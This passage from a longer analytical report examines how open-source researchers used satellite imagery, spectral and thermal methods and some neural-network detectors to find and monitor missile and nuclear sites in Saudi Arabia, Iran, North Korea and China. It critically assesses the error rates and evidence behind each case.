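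Planet supplied that map, using machine learning to trace roads in its images and produce a monthly dataset of road changes at a resolution of 5 m. A mountain road may be only a pixel wide at that resolution, but it continues for hundreds of pixels, which makes it much easier to detect than a truck. OmniSci doesn't specify the kind of machine learning, but it was probably a neural network, the usual tool for tracing roads by then. If so, the first step of the search used a neural network, though one that Planet had built to find roads rather than missiles.

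The center then combined the road map with three measurements of the terrain:

- Elevation is the height above sea level.
- Percent slope is the rise divided by the horizontal distance, times 100, so a 45-degree hillside has a slope of 100%.
- Topographic position compares a point with the land around it. In the usual version, a program subtracts the average elevation of the surroundings, which gives a positive number on a ridge and a negative one in a valley.

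Because fewer than 20 sites were known, the center had analysts examine them and set the parameters partly by hand rather than leave this step to a program. For a hypothetical example, they might have noticed that every known site lay in a valley below 900 m on a slope of less than 15%. The software could then find every new road in the country that led to similar terrain.

An analyst can understand and change such a filter in seconds, unlike a neural network. But fewer than 20 examples are a weak basis for any rule, including one written by people. Suppose there are 19 known sites and the analysts set the limits for each measurement just wide enough to include them all. If a new site of the same type is ranked with them by elevation, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it has a 2 in 20 chance of being the highest or lowest and falling outside the limits. The same is true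 for slope and for position. If the three measurements were independent, the filter would miss about 27% of new sites. Wider limits would catch more of them but also let in more empty valleys.

That estimate covers only sites that resemble the known ones. A base on an old road would not show up in a map of road changes. Earlier analysts may also have found the known sites because new roads drew their attention.

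The search produced "hundreds of potential new sites", which the center planned to explore further and then monitor. Neither the center nor its partners appear to have published how many sites the analysts examined, how many they confirmed, or where any of them are.

Readers can learn very little from the number of candidates without that follow-up. If the share of real sites among 300 candidates were the same as in Missouri's 2017 search, about two would be real, compared with almost 90 at the share from the best 2020 version that kept every site. OmniSci's descriptions don't include enough information to tell which figure is closer. The target is also unclear, because OmniSci describes it as "nuclear sites" in one sentence and possible nuclear missile production sites in the next. The descriptions were advertisements for a talk at which the company presented its product.

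The team could have roughly estimated the method's recall using only the sites it already knew. It could have set the limits using all but one of those sites, checked whether the search found the one left out, and repeated this for each site. OmniSci doesn't mention such a test.

### A missile factory at a known base

The Saudi discovery is much better documented. It began with Sean O'Connor, whose list of air-defense sites the Missouri team later used for training. In July 2013 he published an article in *Jane's Intelligence Review* about Saudi Arabia's missile force, which had bought DF-3 ballistic missiles from China in the 1980s. Researchers already knew of two DF-3 bases, and O'Connor used sharp commercial images to identify a third near Al Watah. Lewis (2013) praised the article that same month in *Saudi Arabia's Strategic Dyad*.

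Lewis later found documents from the contractor that had built the housing there, which confirmed that it was a missile base. The center's analysts named it Dawadmi, after a larger town nearby. They looked at it only every few years, when Google Earth offered a new sharp image for free, and nobody else gave it much attention either.

In the summer of 2018 Fabian Hinz, an analyst at the center, looked at the base again and thought that somebody had built a factory there for solid-propellant missiles. These carry their fuel as a solid block inside the motor and are quicker to launch than liquid-fueled missiles such as the DF-3. Hinz's colleagues did not believe it, because of what they thought Saudi Arabia was likely to do rather than what was in the image. Lewis recalled in *From Bone Saws to Ballistic Missiles* (Lewis and Stein, 2019) that they thought news of such a sale would have leaked,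 and that nobody would be crazy enough to put the factory at a known missile base.

Hinz did not insist. When the team had some free time in the fall, they looked at the images again and decided that Hinz was right. Planet photographed the site for them with one of its higher-resolution satellites, and The Washington Post published the story in January 2019.

At that point Lewis said that the plant looked very Chinese but that this was impossible to prove. Some members of Congress pursued the matter, and in late 2019 US officials confirmed that the intelligence community had also concluded that the site was a missile factory and that China had supplied it. The confirmation of China's role was especially useful because the center had inferred it from the plant's appearance and China's history of missile sales.

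A person found the factory by looking at images of a known base and recognizing what had changed. The analysts used software to view and mark up the images, not to detect the factory.

### What free images could have shown in 2014

Lewis revisited the case in 2021 in Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications*, asking whether the center could have noticed the construction earlier using only free Landsat images with 30 m pixels. Lewis compared an image from April 2013 with one from November 2014. Even a trained eye sees only small differences between them.

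Lewis first ran a commercial change-detection program on the pair of images, and it marked only the shadows. In its simplest form, such a program subtracts one image from the other and highlights the pixels that differ most. The sun is much lower in November than in April. At Dawadmi's latitude, the noon shadow of a 100 m hill is about 26 m long in mid-April and more than 90 m long in mid-November, so a strip of pixels beside every hill is darker in the November image. A few new buildings, each smaller than a pixel or only a little larger, change the image much less.

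Lewis then used spectral classification, which sorts pixels by their color. "Color" here includes infrared light that people can't see. Bare rock, crops and concrete reflect different mixtures of light, and a pixel can reveal the mixture even when it is too coarse to show the shape of a building. Lewis used a program called ENVI and the unsupervised form of the method, in which nobody labels any examples. It works roughly like this:

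1. The program treats each pixel as a list of numbers, one for its brightness in each band. Landsat 8 has seven bands that are useful over land, so each pixel becomes a point in a seven-dimensional space.
2. The user chooses the number of classes, in this case 30. The program places 30 centers among the points and assigns every pixel to the nearest center.
3. It moves each center to the average of its pixels, assigns the pixels again, and repeats this until few of them change class. (This is k-means, a common version. Lewis doesn't name the one used.)
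4. The analyst compares the classes with a sharp image from the same period and looks for one that matches the buildings.
5. The analyst maps that class in a later image and checks whether it has spread.

At Dawadmi, Class 30 included most of the buildings and some disturbed earth, but not all man-made features. By November 2014 it covered a much larger area, which matched the expansion of the base visible in a sharper image from Planet. Shadows had changed in this comparison too, but the changes moved pixels between classes that the analyst was not examining.

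Unlike a neural network that searches for missile sites, the method analyzes each pixel without using the pixels around it, so it can't recognize a ring of launch pads or a row of workshops. It can only show that there is more built-up or disturbed ground than before, which may be enough to decide whether to buy a sharp image.

Lewis concluded that the center could have automated the whole procedure and received an alert several years earlier, before the factory was complete, and that this might have changed the policy debate. An earlier automated alert is plausible because Landsat 8 passes over the same spot every 16 days and the desert there is seldom cloudy. The satellite had roughly 80 more chances to photograph the site between November 2014 and the summer of 2018.

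The demonstration was easier than real monitoring would be, because Lewis already knew where to look, which two dates to compare and what had been built. The analyst also has to make sure that Class 30 refers to the same thing in both images, since the program numbers its classes arbitrarily and the light changes with the season. Lewis doesn't explain how the team handled this.

The article also gives no count of false alarms. A center that watched 200 sites with one Landsat satellite would make about 4,600 comparisons a year. If 1% of them produced false alerts, analysts would have 46 to examine, or about one a week, which they could manage. But they would also have to examine correct alerts about new barracks, roads and sports fields, which would usually be uninteresting. Running the same procedure on 50 other Saudi sites for the same 19 months would give a fair idea of the workload.

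An early alert would not have removed the second cause of the delay either. In 2018 the center's analysts could see a completed or nearly completed plant, and a colleague told them what it was, but they still took until the fall to agree. In 2014 they would have seen only a construction site. Lewis's article also serves as a recommendation of ENVI, and the software's present owner, NV5, promotes it on its website in *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* (2021). But the spectral method is decades old, and an analyst could apply it with free software.

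The problem at Dawadmi was therefore mainly one of deciding which of the many known sites deserved attention, and the center had put this one near the bottom of its list. A crude automatic alarm is most valuable at sites like this, which nobody thinks are worth an analyst's time.

### Why uranium mines are harder

The center found that uranium, unlike buildings, does not stand out from desert in 30 m pixels. In *Eyes on U* (Liu, Rodgers and colleagues, 2019), the last of four papers on monitoring uranium production from space, the center's researchers tried to find a spectral signature for open-pit uranium mines, a pattern of reflected light that would distinguish them from other mines.

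The researchers used images from Hyperion, a sensor on a NASA satellite that operated from 2000 to 2017. Hyperion split light into 220 narrow bands, many more than Landsat. The researchers outlined a uniform patch of ground, such as a pile of mining waste, and averaged the brightness of its pixels in each band over several images. They could then plot the 220 averages as a curve and compare it with the curve for another mine.

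The attempt to detect uranium failed because ore contains too little of it to have a detectable effect on a 30 m pixel. A building 20 m square fills 44% of such a pixel, while uranium makes up well under 1% of ordinary ore. Better software can't solve this because the sensor doesn't record the signal. Liu and colleagues write in one place that the low concentration rules out a signature for uranium at 30 m, but later that Hyperion images have shown promise for a database of signatures. Their own attempt supports the first statement. In 2024, Lewis still said that this kind of imaging could help identify uranium mines.

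Uranium mines are hard to tell from copper mines in ordinary pictures because the two use much of the same equipment. Liu and colleagues suggest several clues. A plant for ion exchange, a chemical method of extracting metal from a solution, is strong evidence of uranium, since few other mines use it. A plant for electrowinning, which extracts metal from a solution with an electric current, suggests copper, and they write that it can rule out uranium with fairly high certainty. But their example of electrowinning is Olympic Dam in Australia, which produces both copper and uranium. An analyst who applied the rule strictly would wrongly rule out uranium there, and a government might use a copper mine to hide uranium mining.

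Uranium mines that use in situ leaching barely look like mines. Operators pump a solution underground to dissolve the uranium and then pump it back up, so the main traces on the surface are small boreholes. These mines still need a large processing plant, but it may be somewhere else. Analysts may have to rely on indirect signs, such as heavy truck traffic to a place that otherwise seems inactive.

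Thermal images can also mislead. Near Fuzhou in China, the researchers found a warm patch that was a steep hillside facing the sun. Sheet metal can appear colder than it is. In 2019, public thermal images were also so coarse that it was hard to tell which building the heat came from, but SatVu's sharper images should reduce this problem.

Near-infrared images helped explain a green area in a lake at Pyongsan, where North Korea mines and mills uranium. In an ordinary image, the green area could have been algae. Healthy plants reflect near-infrared light strongly and usually appear bright red in processed images. In the infrared version, the surrounding farmland turned red but the green area stayed green. Liu and colleagues conclude that it was very likely chemical runoff from the mill. The comparison is good evidence against algae, but it doesn't identify the chemical.

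The paper discusses using machine learning to scan images from around the world for undeclared mines, but it contains no trained model or search results. Such a model would be hard to build because people would first have to label the examples, and they can confuse uranium mines with copper mines. A network could probably learn to find mines in general, which would at least shorten the list of sites to check. To tell uranium mines from copper mines, it would need a consistent visible difference, and Liu and colleagues found only partial ones.

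### Two seconds of video from Natanz

In 2025 the center studied the air defenses around Natanz, one of Iran's main nuclear sites, a subject close to Missouri's but with an entirely different approach. Iran had released a video for the anniversary of Israeli strikes on a drone facility near Natanz. For about two seconds, it showed the inside of a command center, where three screens displayed information from four radars.

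The analysts used this information to find the radars in satellite images and identify them, as Breaking Defense's *Iran’s air defenses around Natanz nuclear site more ‘brittle’ than expected* reported. They concluded that one was an Iranian Najm 804, which belongs to the Khordad-15 missile system. Two were descendants of the P-12, an early Soviet radar, and the fourth was part of a Russian Tor missile system. The report describes no automated search. (Analysts at Stanford did use a commercial detection program at Natanz, to count vehicles, according to Defense One (2021).)

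The video gave the analysts a starting point, so they did not have to search a large area. It also offered evidence about whether the radars shared data, whereas satellite images can show only where the radars are. The command center displayed the radars on different screens, so the analysts inferred that the systems could not work together well and that an attacker might get through the defenses more easily.

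This inference is weaker than the identification of the radars. At least two of the four radars shared one of the three screens, so the separation was not complete, and the operators may have had other reasons for keeping displays apart. Sam Lair, a researcher at the center, also said it was hard to generalize from Natanz to the rest of Iran.

Iran could also have staged the scene. Lair doubted it, because the makers of many other Iranian videos had carefully blurred such monitors, and thought that somebody had made a mistake. Satellite images can help detect a fake, since the radars would have to be in the right places on the ground, but they cannot show whether real radars had misleading screens.

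Breaking Defense published the analysis on May 15, 2025, and put it back on its home page when Israel attacked Natanz and other sites in Iran shortly afterward. Lair had said the finding made surprisingly little difference to the prospects of a strike on Natanz, because the important parts of the site were deep underground.

### The center in 2026

The graduate school that houses the center is closing. According to Middlebury, its trustees voted in August 2025 to end the institute's in-person degree programs and two of its online ones, and the college decided in April 2026 to wind down the remaining online master's programs in August 2027. Middlebury also announced that Soka University of America has agreed to buy the Monterey campus and plans to continue some of the graduate programs there from the fall of 2027.

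The center is staying open. The trustees chose to keep the centers that fund themselves, and Middlebury listed this one among them, with offices in Monterey, Washington, Vermont and Vienna. Soka said in a statement quoted by MultiLingual that the center's building in Monterey will remain in use under Middlebury after June 2027. *CNS Summer Undergraduate Fellows Share Research with Longtime Supporters* (Toki, 2026) reports that the center's undergraduate summer fellows presented their research as usual on July 31, 2026.

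It may have more trouble finding people. Three of the eight people who wrote the uranium study were graduate research assistants, and a center next to a graduate school can recruit such assistants easily. The undergraduates in Vermont may partly make up for any shortage.

Several of the analysts behind the center's image work have also left. Melissa Hanham had gone to the One Earth Future Foundation by the time the uranium study appeared. Hinz was out of work in January 2019, when the Saudi discovery became public, and Lewis was trying to hire Hinz back. Decker Eveleth, who had earlier found Chinese missile silos by eye, was at CNA, a research organization near Washington, by September 2024. That month, in *Busting the Burevestnik*, Lewis and Eveleth (2024) discussed Eveleth's latest find, the probable launch site of a nuclear-powered Russian missile. Eveleth had found the site in Planet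 images with some help from Lewis.

Lewis was still a professor at the Middlebury Institute then. In December 2026, Lewis's introduction on *Moscow Storage Wars* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), an episode of the same podcast, no longer mentioned Middlebury. Lewis was now a lecturer at Stanford University and a fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia.

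## Stanford's measurements of activity at Natanz and Yongbyon

Researchers at Stanford University measured activity at two sites whose locations they already knew, Iran's enrichment complex at Natanz and North Korea's reactors at Yongbyon. They did not have to sort through thousands of false candidates, but a measurement is harder to check than the discovery of a site. A skeptic can buy a new image of a missile base, but can only check a count of vehicles in a parking lot one morning in 2020 by recounting them in the old image.

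### A class project on Natanz

In July 2020 an explosion destroyed a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran called it sabotage, and the head of its atomic energy organization promised to rebuild in "the heart of the mountains", according to Deccan Herald's *Iran is moving key facility at nuclear site underground, satellite images show*.

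Two Stanford students, Arelena Shala and Katharine Leede, studied the new site for a course on verifying arms control treaties, taught by Rose Gottemoeller, a former US under secretary of state. *A class project shines new light on an Iranian nuclear facility*, an account by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), describes the project. Allison Puccioni, an imagery analyst affiliated with the center, offered to connect the students with the satellite company BlackSky. They also worked with Orbital Insight, whose software detects objects in images.

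The study, which appeared in *Janes Intelligence Review* in mid-2021, combined three kinds of evidence:

- Orbital Insight's detector counted vehicles in 84 images from May 2018 to May 2021. It covered the parking lot outside the main complex and a construction support area at the new site.
- The students followed new roads and growing mounds of excavated earth from June 2020 to April 2021.
- BlackSky took bursts of pictures during a single pass, which the students joined into an animation. It showed vehicles moving back and forth in front of a tunnel entrance, so they were probably grading the road. The students thought that the purpose was to move something heavy into the tunnel, which is more of a guess.

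The students concluded that construction began between August 30 and September 14, 2020, and that the number of vehicles rose ninefold over the next three months.

*Update on New Construction Activity at Natanz*, by Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, refers to a report of October 7, 2020, in which their institute had already identified a former gunnery range that Iran was turning into a staging area, so the detector did not discover the site. In *Update on Natanz* (2021), they say they could locate the tunnel entrances with certainty by January 2021. Both updates relied on sharp images and independently support the claim that Iran was building there, but neither includes a check of the vehicle counts.

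### How reliable the nine-fold rise is

A detector misses some vehicles and mistakes other objects for vehicles. With *N* vehicles present, a recall of *r* and *f* false detections, its count is *rN* + *f*.

If the actual number of vehicles rises from 4 to 36, a detector that finds 72% of them in both periods, with no false detections, will still show a ninefold rise because the error cancels out. A detector that finds every vehicle but also mistakes four rocks for vehicles each time will count 8 and then 40, a fivefold rise. Steady errors leave the ratio unchanged or make it too small, but errors that change between the two periods can make it too large or too small.

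Real detectors make errors of this size. In a student project at Duke University (2022), a detector counted cars in 18 parking lots in Durham, North Carolina, with 92.6% precision and 72.3% recall. For every 100 cars, it would report about 78 objects, 72 of them real cars. Even people can disagree about the true count. Maxar (2020), which sells satellite images, gives an example from one of its sharpest pictures, in which people disagree about whether a parking lot holds five cars or six.

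None of the public accounts of the Natanz study gives an error rate for its detector, and the full article is available only to subscribers (Janes, 2021). The best clue is a product that appears to be related. Airbus and Orbital Insight developed software to count cars for a supermarket chain, according to Airbus' *Automated monitoring of supermarket parking lots*. The marketplace UP42 sells a car detector for the same satellites, and the detector's identifier ends in "oi". According to UP42's manual, *Car detection*, it has trouble with desert, heavy shadow and closely parked vehicles, and works best in North America and Europe. UP42 says an outside tester tried it on about 100,000 labeled cars, but gives no score.

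The reported rise at Natanz ran from September into December, as shadows were lengthening. A truck 3 m high there casts a noon shadow of about 1.8 m in mid-September and 4.6 m in mid-December. A longer shadow can hide a neighboring car or be mistaken for one. If the lot also filled up, the detector may have counted vehicles parked close together as one, making the reported rise too small.

The timing of the images can cause larger errors. There was one image every 13 days on average, so the 15-day window for the start of construction may just be the gap between two usable images. BlackSky photographs some places several times a day, so its images come from different hours. If a site has 4 vehicles at dawn and 36 at 11 a.m., comparing images from those two times would show a nine-fold rise even if the site's daily routine had not changed. Images taken on a Friday, the day of rest in Iran,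 would also show less activity. If the team received more images once construction began, it had more chances to capture an unusually busy day, which could inflate the measured rise if the figure compares peaks instead of averages.

The number of vehicles almost certainly rose. To produce a nine-fold increase by error alone, the detector would have had to miss at least 89% of the vehicles at the start and almost none later, and the new roads and mounds of earth also indicate growing activity. But the public accounts don't give the starting count. If it was two vehicles, counting one more or one fewer at the start would have changed the result to six-fold or eighteen-fold.

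A manual count would have settled much of this. At ten minutes per image, one student could have counted the vehicles in 84 images in 14 hours, and even a sample of 20 would have provided an error rate for this site. The argument for automation is stronger for a global search. James Crawford, who founded Orbital Insight, told Defense One that it would take 8 million analysts to look at the whole Earth every day.

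Janes named BlackSky and Orbital Insight as partners in the study, and GPS World's *Geospatial imagery shows activity at Iranian nuclear facility* presented it as a demonstration of what BlackSky's images could do. The detector is a bigger concern than the source of the images. Other companies photographed the same construction, but outsiders couldn't examine the detector, and a seller has little reason to publish a low score for its own product.

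### From vehicles to a purpose

A vehicle count can show when work speeds up or slows down, but not what the workers are building. A ninefold rise would also fit a missile base or an ordinary mine. Shala and Leede were highly confident that they were watching the construction of a centrifuge assembly plant, but that confidence must have come mostly from other evidence. Iran had announced the plant, and the tunnels were next to the country's main enrichment complex.

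A site near Behjatabad, halfway between Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, shows how much this context matters. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that analysts found new roads, tunnels and the beginnings of a security fence there but could not determine the site's purpose. Sam Lair, who earlier worked on the Natanz air-defense study at the Middlebury center, thought it might be a missile base because of its location and tunnel entrances, but said it was too early to tell.

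Progress is also hard to judge from outside. The number of vehicles at Natanz fell in the spring of 2021, and that July Puccioni told Defense One that the facility was mostly complete. Puccioni expected that centrifuge assembly might begin in 18 months to two years, or by mid-2023. Robert Munks, the editor of the Janes journal, was more careful, saying only that some of the excavation might be nearly finished.

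Five years later, Iran was still building at the site, now usually called Pickaxe Mountain. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, tracks the site through six years of radar and optical images. It describes heavy construction until April 2024, a quieter period, and then more road activity in 2026 than ever before. The drop in vehicles in 2021 was therefore probably a lull or a shift to work underground. Iran may also have enlarged its plans, in which case the forecast was reasonable for the original building.

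CSIS lists three possible uses for the tunnels: assembling centrifuges, enriching uranium, or other work related to nuclear weapons. It doubts that Iran is enriching uranium there yet, partly because the images show only construction vehicles and equipment. In this case, the type of vehicle was more informative than the number. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges inside. IAEA director Rafael Grossi said that images showed movement around the site but that inspectors did not know what was happening inside, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026).

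### Heat from a reactor at Yongbyon

Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes the university's second project, an experiment in which analysts and student researchers compared thermal images with ordinary images and other open sources. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) supported the work, which took place in a teaching setting. The institute reported that the experiment confirmed a dormant North Korean reactor was "now likely operational".

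The unnamed reactor was almost certainly the Experimental Light Water Reactor (ELWR) at Yongbyon. Puccioni and Sulgiye Park, another Stanford researcher on the project, analyzed it in *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (38 North, 2024). "Dormant" is a loose description because the reactor had looked complete from the outside since 2013 but had never clearly run.

Park and Puccioni used thermal images taken by SatVu's first satellite in late 2023. An older reactor next door served as a comparison because analysts already had good evidence that it was running. Its reactor building and turbine hall were hot, it gave off steam, and it released warm water into the river. The light water reactor released more warm water, but its dome and turbine hall were much cooler, although it was designed to produce about four times as much heat. Its only clear hot spot appeared to be the electrical switchyard.

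Park and Puccioni considered two explanations. North Korea might have been testing the pumps and pipes with water from a temporary heater, while the switchyard brought in power from the grid, or the light water reactor might have started at low power, since new reactors usually take six months to a year to reach full power. The dome's thick walls would hide some heat, but Park and Puccioni doubted the walls could hide most of it. The warm water was also ambiguous, because the light water reactor may draw in river water that the older reactor has already heated.

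Analysts did all of this reasoning themselves. They used a 2013 picture of an open trench to work out which building one of the discharge pipes came from. The institute held an event on early approaches to automating such analysis, but said that no existing method could automatically judge whether a site was making weapons.

Analysts had compared ordinary and thermal images before. 38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016) used thermal images to support reports that the same reactor was not yet running. SatVu's pictures were sharper, but the Stanford experiment did not measure how much they improved the analysts' judgment. A fair test would choose reactors whose operating records are public, give one group of analysts ordinary images and another group both kinds, and compare their answers.

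### Whether others agreed

The IAEA had reached a similar conclusion about a month earlier, in December 2023. It said the warm water indicated that the reactor had gone critical, meaning that its nuclear chain reaction was self-sustaining, but that it could not confirm this without access. The agreement is encouraging, but the two assessments are not fully independent because both relied heavily on the same water.

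Later sources still differed on when the reactor began operating. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) said that start-up testing seemed to be continuing 15 months after the strong outflow began. *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea* (Gustavsson, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) gives October 2023 as the start of operation. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since "testing" can include running a reactor at low power. Daily NK's *Satellite imagery shows Yongbyon nuclear complex in active modernization phase* reported that images from December 2025 and March 2026 showed cooling water from both reactors.

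SatVu was less cautious than Park and Puccioni, who had used its images and emphasized how little heat came from the new reactor's dome. SatVu's *Use case* (2024), which promotes the company's product, reports thermal activity over both reactors on November 23 and says the heat clearly indicated an operating site.

Researchers at CSIS tested the method more systematically in *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, though with Landsat's much coarser images. They compared 29 sets of images from 2022 to 2024 with other reports of when the reactors had run. During operation, they found strong heat in eight months, weak heat in seven and none in at least one. If only strong heat counts as a detection, the method detected operation in at most 50% of those months.

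The Stanford researchers found no strong heat when the reactors were known to be off, and concluded that strong heat is good evidence of operation. That is plausible, but they describe only three images from around the time of an interruption. Finding no false alarms in three images is statistically compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 63%. The reports they used for comparison were also based partly on satellite images, since no inspectors were there to record whether the reactors were running.

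North Korea may have made the method less useful. The older reactor's building has shown no heat from outside since a renovation in the summer of 2025, although its cooling water indicates that the reactor is running, according to Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon*. The likely cause is insulating cladding, which may be meant to hide heat from thermal satellites, though insulation also has ordinary uses.

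Even a perfect heat measurement wouldn't reveal the purpose of the light water reactor. Its power lines suggest that it is meant to generate electricity, but it could also make about 20 kg of plutonium a year, compared with up to 6 kg for the older reactor. 38 North explains that a government seeking plutonium for weapons would probably remove the fuel early. Short runs and frequent shutdowns would therefore be a better hint of military use than heat, and analysts could look for them in the flow of cooling water.

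### Cooling towers with official records

A study from Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US government, had much better ground truth. In *Inferring the Operational Status of Nuclear Facilities with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gastelum and Shead (2018) tested the simple rule that a plant is running if a photograph shows a large curved cooling tower and a plume of steam. They used photographs from Flickr, mostly taken from the ground, so the study is a point of comparison for satellite methods, not an example of one.

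The Stanford researchers first checked the rule without a neural network. They labeled 4,460 photographs by hand and found 236 that showed cooling towers near 22 US nuclear power sites. Then they used official outage records to find each plant's output on the day of the photograph, and counted the plant as running if it produced at least half its capacity.

Next they trained networks to recognize towers and plumes. More than 10,000 small networks trained from scratch reached accuracies of only 60% to 80% because there were too few photographs. A network already trained on a large collection of ordinary pictures did better. One version labeled towers and plumes separately, and another sorted each photograph into one of four classes.

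| Who or what read the photographs | Precision, "running" | Recall, "running" | Precision, "not running" | Recall, "not running" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 95% | 89% | 91% |
| Network, separate labels | 95% | 83% | 66% | 87% |
| Network, four classes | 94% | 87% | 71% | 86% |

The paper's headline accuracy of over 90% is for recognizing towers and plumes in the full collection, not for judging whether a plant was running. When the network with separate labels classified a plant as not running, it was wrong about a third of the time. Weather or darkness can hide a plume, and the network also missed some plumes that people saw. As with heat at Yongbyon, a visible plume is much stronger evidence that a plant was running than the absence of a plume is evidence that it was not.

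The figures may also overstate the network's performance. Many of the 236 photographs show the same plants, and Gastelum and Shead don't make clear whether the training data included some of them. Gastelum was also one of the three guest editors who arranged the peer review of the special issue's papers.

The rule works only if the analyst knows which plant is in the picture, because coal plants use the same cooling towers. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, a nuclear plant stands next to a coal plant that also has them. The rule would not help with the two reactors at Yongbyon, which are cooled by river water.

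## Chinese missile silo fields found by eye

In the summer of 2021, researchers found three fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern China. A silo is a concrete shaft that holds a missile upright under a heavy lid. China was operating 18 to 20 silos at the time, and the new fields had room for about 320. The researchers searched commercial satellite images for a kind of inflatable dome that had appeared at a training area a few months earlier. None of them is known to have used a neural network.

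### From a television clip to a dome

The Chinese state television channel CCTV-7 had shown a column of missile trucks on the move. In January 2019, Hans Kristensen matched the footage with satellite images and placed the trucks on a highway outside Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese DF-26 Missile Launchers Deploy To New Missile Training Area* (2019), he then searched the surrounding area using three image services and identified more than 100 launch pads for mobile launchers.

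Kristensen kept watching the area. In September 2019, the Federation of American Scientists' *New Missile Silo And DF-41 Launchers* reported what might be a new type of silo there, but cautioned that no official had confirmed it. By February 2021, Kristensen had counted 16 suspected silos, according to the Federation's *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. Over two years of mapping, he looked for new structures in free Sentinel-2 images and then examined them in sharper Maxar images, which cost too much to use for searching a large area.

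Crews had built the earlier silos under solid sheds, but they covered the 11 newest construction sites with air domes, like those over indoor tennis courts. Kristensen took the covers for climate tents or inflated bubbles. Air domes keep out sandstorms, hide the work from satellites, and stop concrete from freezing in winter, when temperatures at Jilantai can fall below -25 °C.

The domes concealed the details of the silos but made their locations much easier to find. The most common type of dome covers about 4,125 square meters, or some 41 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. The lid of a finished silo at Jilantai is about 6 m wide, which is less than one pixel.

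Crews had started work on a field of about 120 silos, and 11 months later nobody outside government had noticed. At that point, Kristensen thought that a couple of new silo clusters might eventually appear at existing missile bases. *Why the Experts Missed China’s Nuclear Expansion* (Eveleth and Panda, 2026) discusses why so many specialists did not foresee the buildup. One likely reason is that China had kept a small arsenal for decades, so few people thought of searching the desert for hundreds of silos.

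### Three fields in six weeks

| Field | Who disclosed it | Date in 2021 | Silos planned | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen, Gansu | Middlebury's Monterey center | June 30 | about 120 | 11 solid sheds, then rectangular domes |
| Hami, Xinjiang | Federation of American Scientists | July 26 | about 110 | rectangular domes, most of a longer type |
| Hanggin Banner, near Ordos, Inner Mongolia | China Aerospace Studies Institute | August 12 | about 90 | round domes |

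Jeffrey Lewis had asked Decker Eveleth, an undergraduate on a fellowship at the Monterey center, to look for patterns in the Inner Mongolian silos, according to *Satellite images reveal nearly 120 new missile silos in China*. Eveleth had already helped map China's missile brigades, writes Emily Cipriani in her account of the discovery for Middlebury. In 2020, Eveleth and Scott LaFoy also pointed out large sheds over old missile launch sites at Sundian, in Henan province.

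Eveleth found the field near Yumen by searching images from Planet. It covered about 1,800 square kilometers of desert, and *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos* (2021) puts neighboring sites about two miles (3 km) apart. That fits the spacing at Jilantai, where the silos are 2.2 to 4.4 km apart. Eveleth then used Planet's older images to date the start of construction to March 2020. Lewis said they had suspected there might be silos there but had expected far fewer.

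Matt Korda, Kristensen's colleague, took up the search after Eveleth's discovery. *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China*, a New York Times report archived by News Sniffer, says he searched the dry parts of Xinjiang for inflatable domes. The field he found near Hami covers about 800 square kilometers, according to WTOP's *China appears to be expanding its nuclear capabilities, new report says* (2021).

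Most of the Hami silos did not exist yet. CCAS's *China Is Constructing a Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, a summary of the original report, describes 14 domes and another 19 cleared sites. Korda and Kristensen estimated about 110 silos by extending the grid that these 33 sites formed. The extrapolation was bold, but it seems to have been right, since a tally published in May 2022 listed 319 silos in various stages of construction across the three fields.

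The China Aerospace Studies Institute, which disclosed the third field, belongs to the US Air Force, as the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* notes. So only two of the three discoveries came from outside government.

Neither Eveleth nor Korda seems to have published how long the search took or how much land it covered. The Missouri students who looked for air-defense sites by eye covered about 1,570 square kilometers an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 1,000 hours to search all of Xinjiang. The reports on Yumen and Hami were 26 days, or 624 hours, apart, so Korda must have searched much faster or skipped most of the province.

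Both are plausible. A silo field is a far bigger target than an air-defense site, and a searcher doesn't need to see every dome. If the Hami field were a square, it would be 28 km wide. A person who examined a strip 4 km wide every 20 km would be certain to cross it after looking at a fifth of the land. (That works for a complete field. In July 2021, with work under way at less than a third of the sites, the same shortcut could have missed it.)

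The dome also sped up discovery. The Yumen field had been under construction for about 15 months when it became public, and the Hami field for about five.

### Whether a network would have flagged the domes

There were enough older silos to train a network. The United States had 450, Russia about 130 in operation and China at most 20, and the Missouri team had built a working search tool from 94 sites. But three quarters of the older silos were American and only about 3% were Chinese. More importantly, nearly all were finished, so the network would have learned to recognize a small lid in a fenced clearing with an access road. A dome hides the lid and looks nothing like it.

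Such a network would probably have given the domes low scores. This would be easy to test by training a network on silos completed before 2020 and running it on images of Yumen from spring 2021, but no one appears to have published the result.

A detector for the solid sheds might have done better. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* reports that the first 11 shelters at Yumen, which went up between March and October 2020, were identical to the first four at Jilantai. In 2018, researchers had described a similar shed, 32 m by 66 m with a gabled roof, at another Chinese test site. Software that looked for such sheds in the desert could in principle have found Yumen eight months before Eveleth did. But it would have had fewer than a dozen training examples, and gabled sheds look like warehouses from above.

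Eveleth and Korda needed very few examples because they could interpret the domes at Jilantai. The domes stood in an area where China's missile force trains, near silos that Kristensen had watched crews dig. If the force was practicing a new way of building silos, it would probably use the same method elsewhere, and a large field would need a lot of flat, empty land. A network that scores image chips can't make that inference, because it only measures how closely each chip resembles its training examples.

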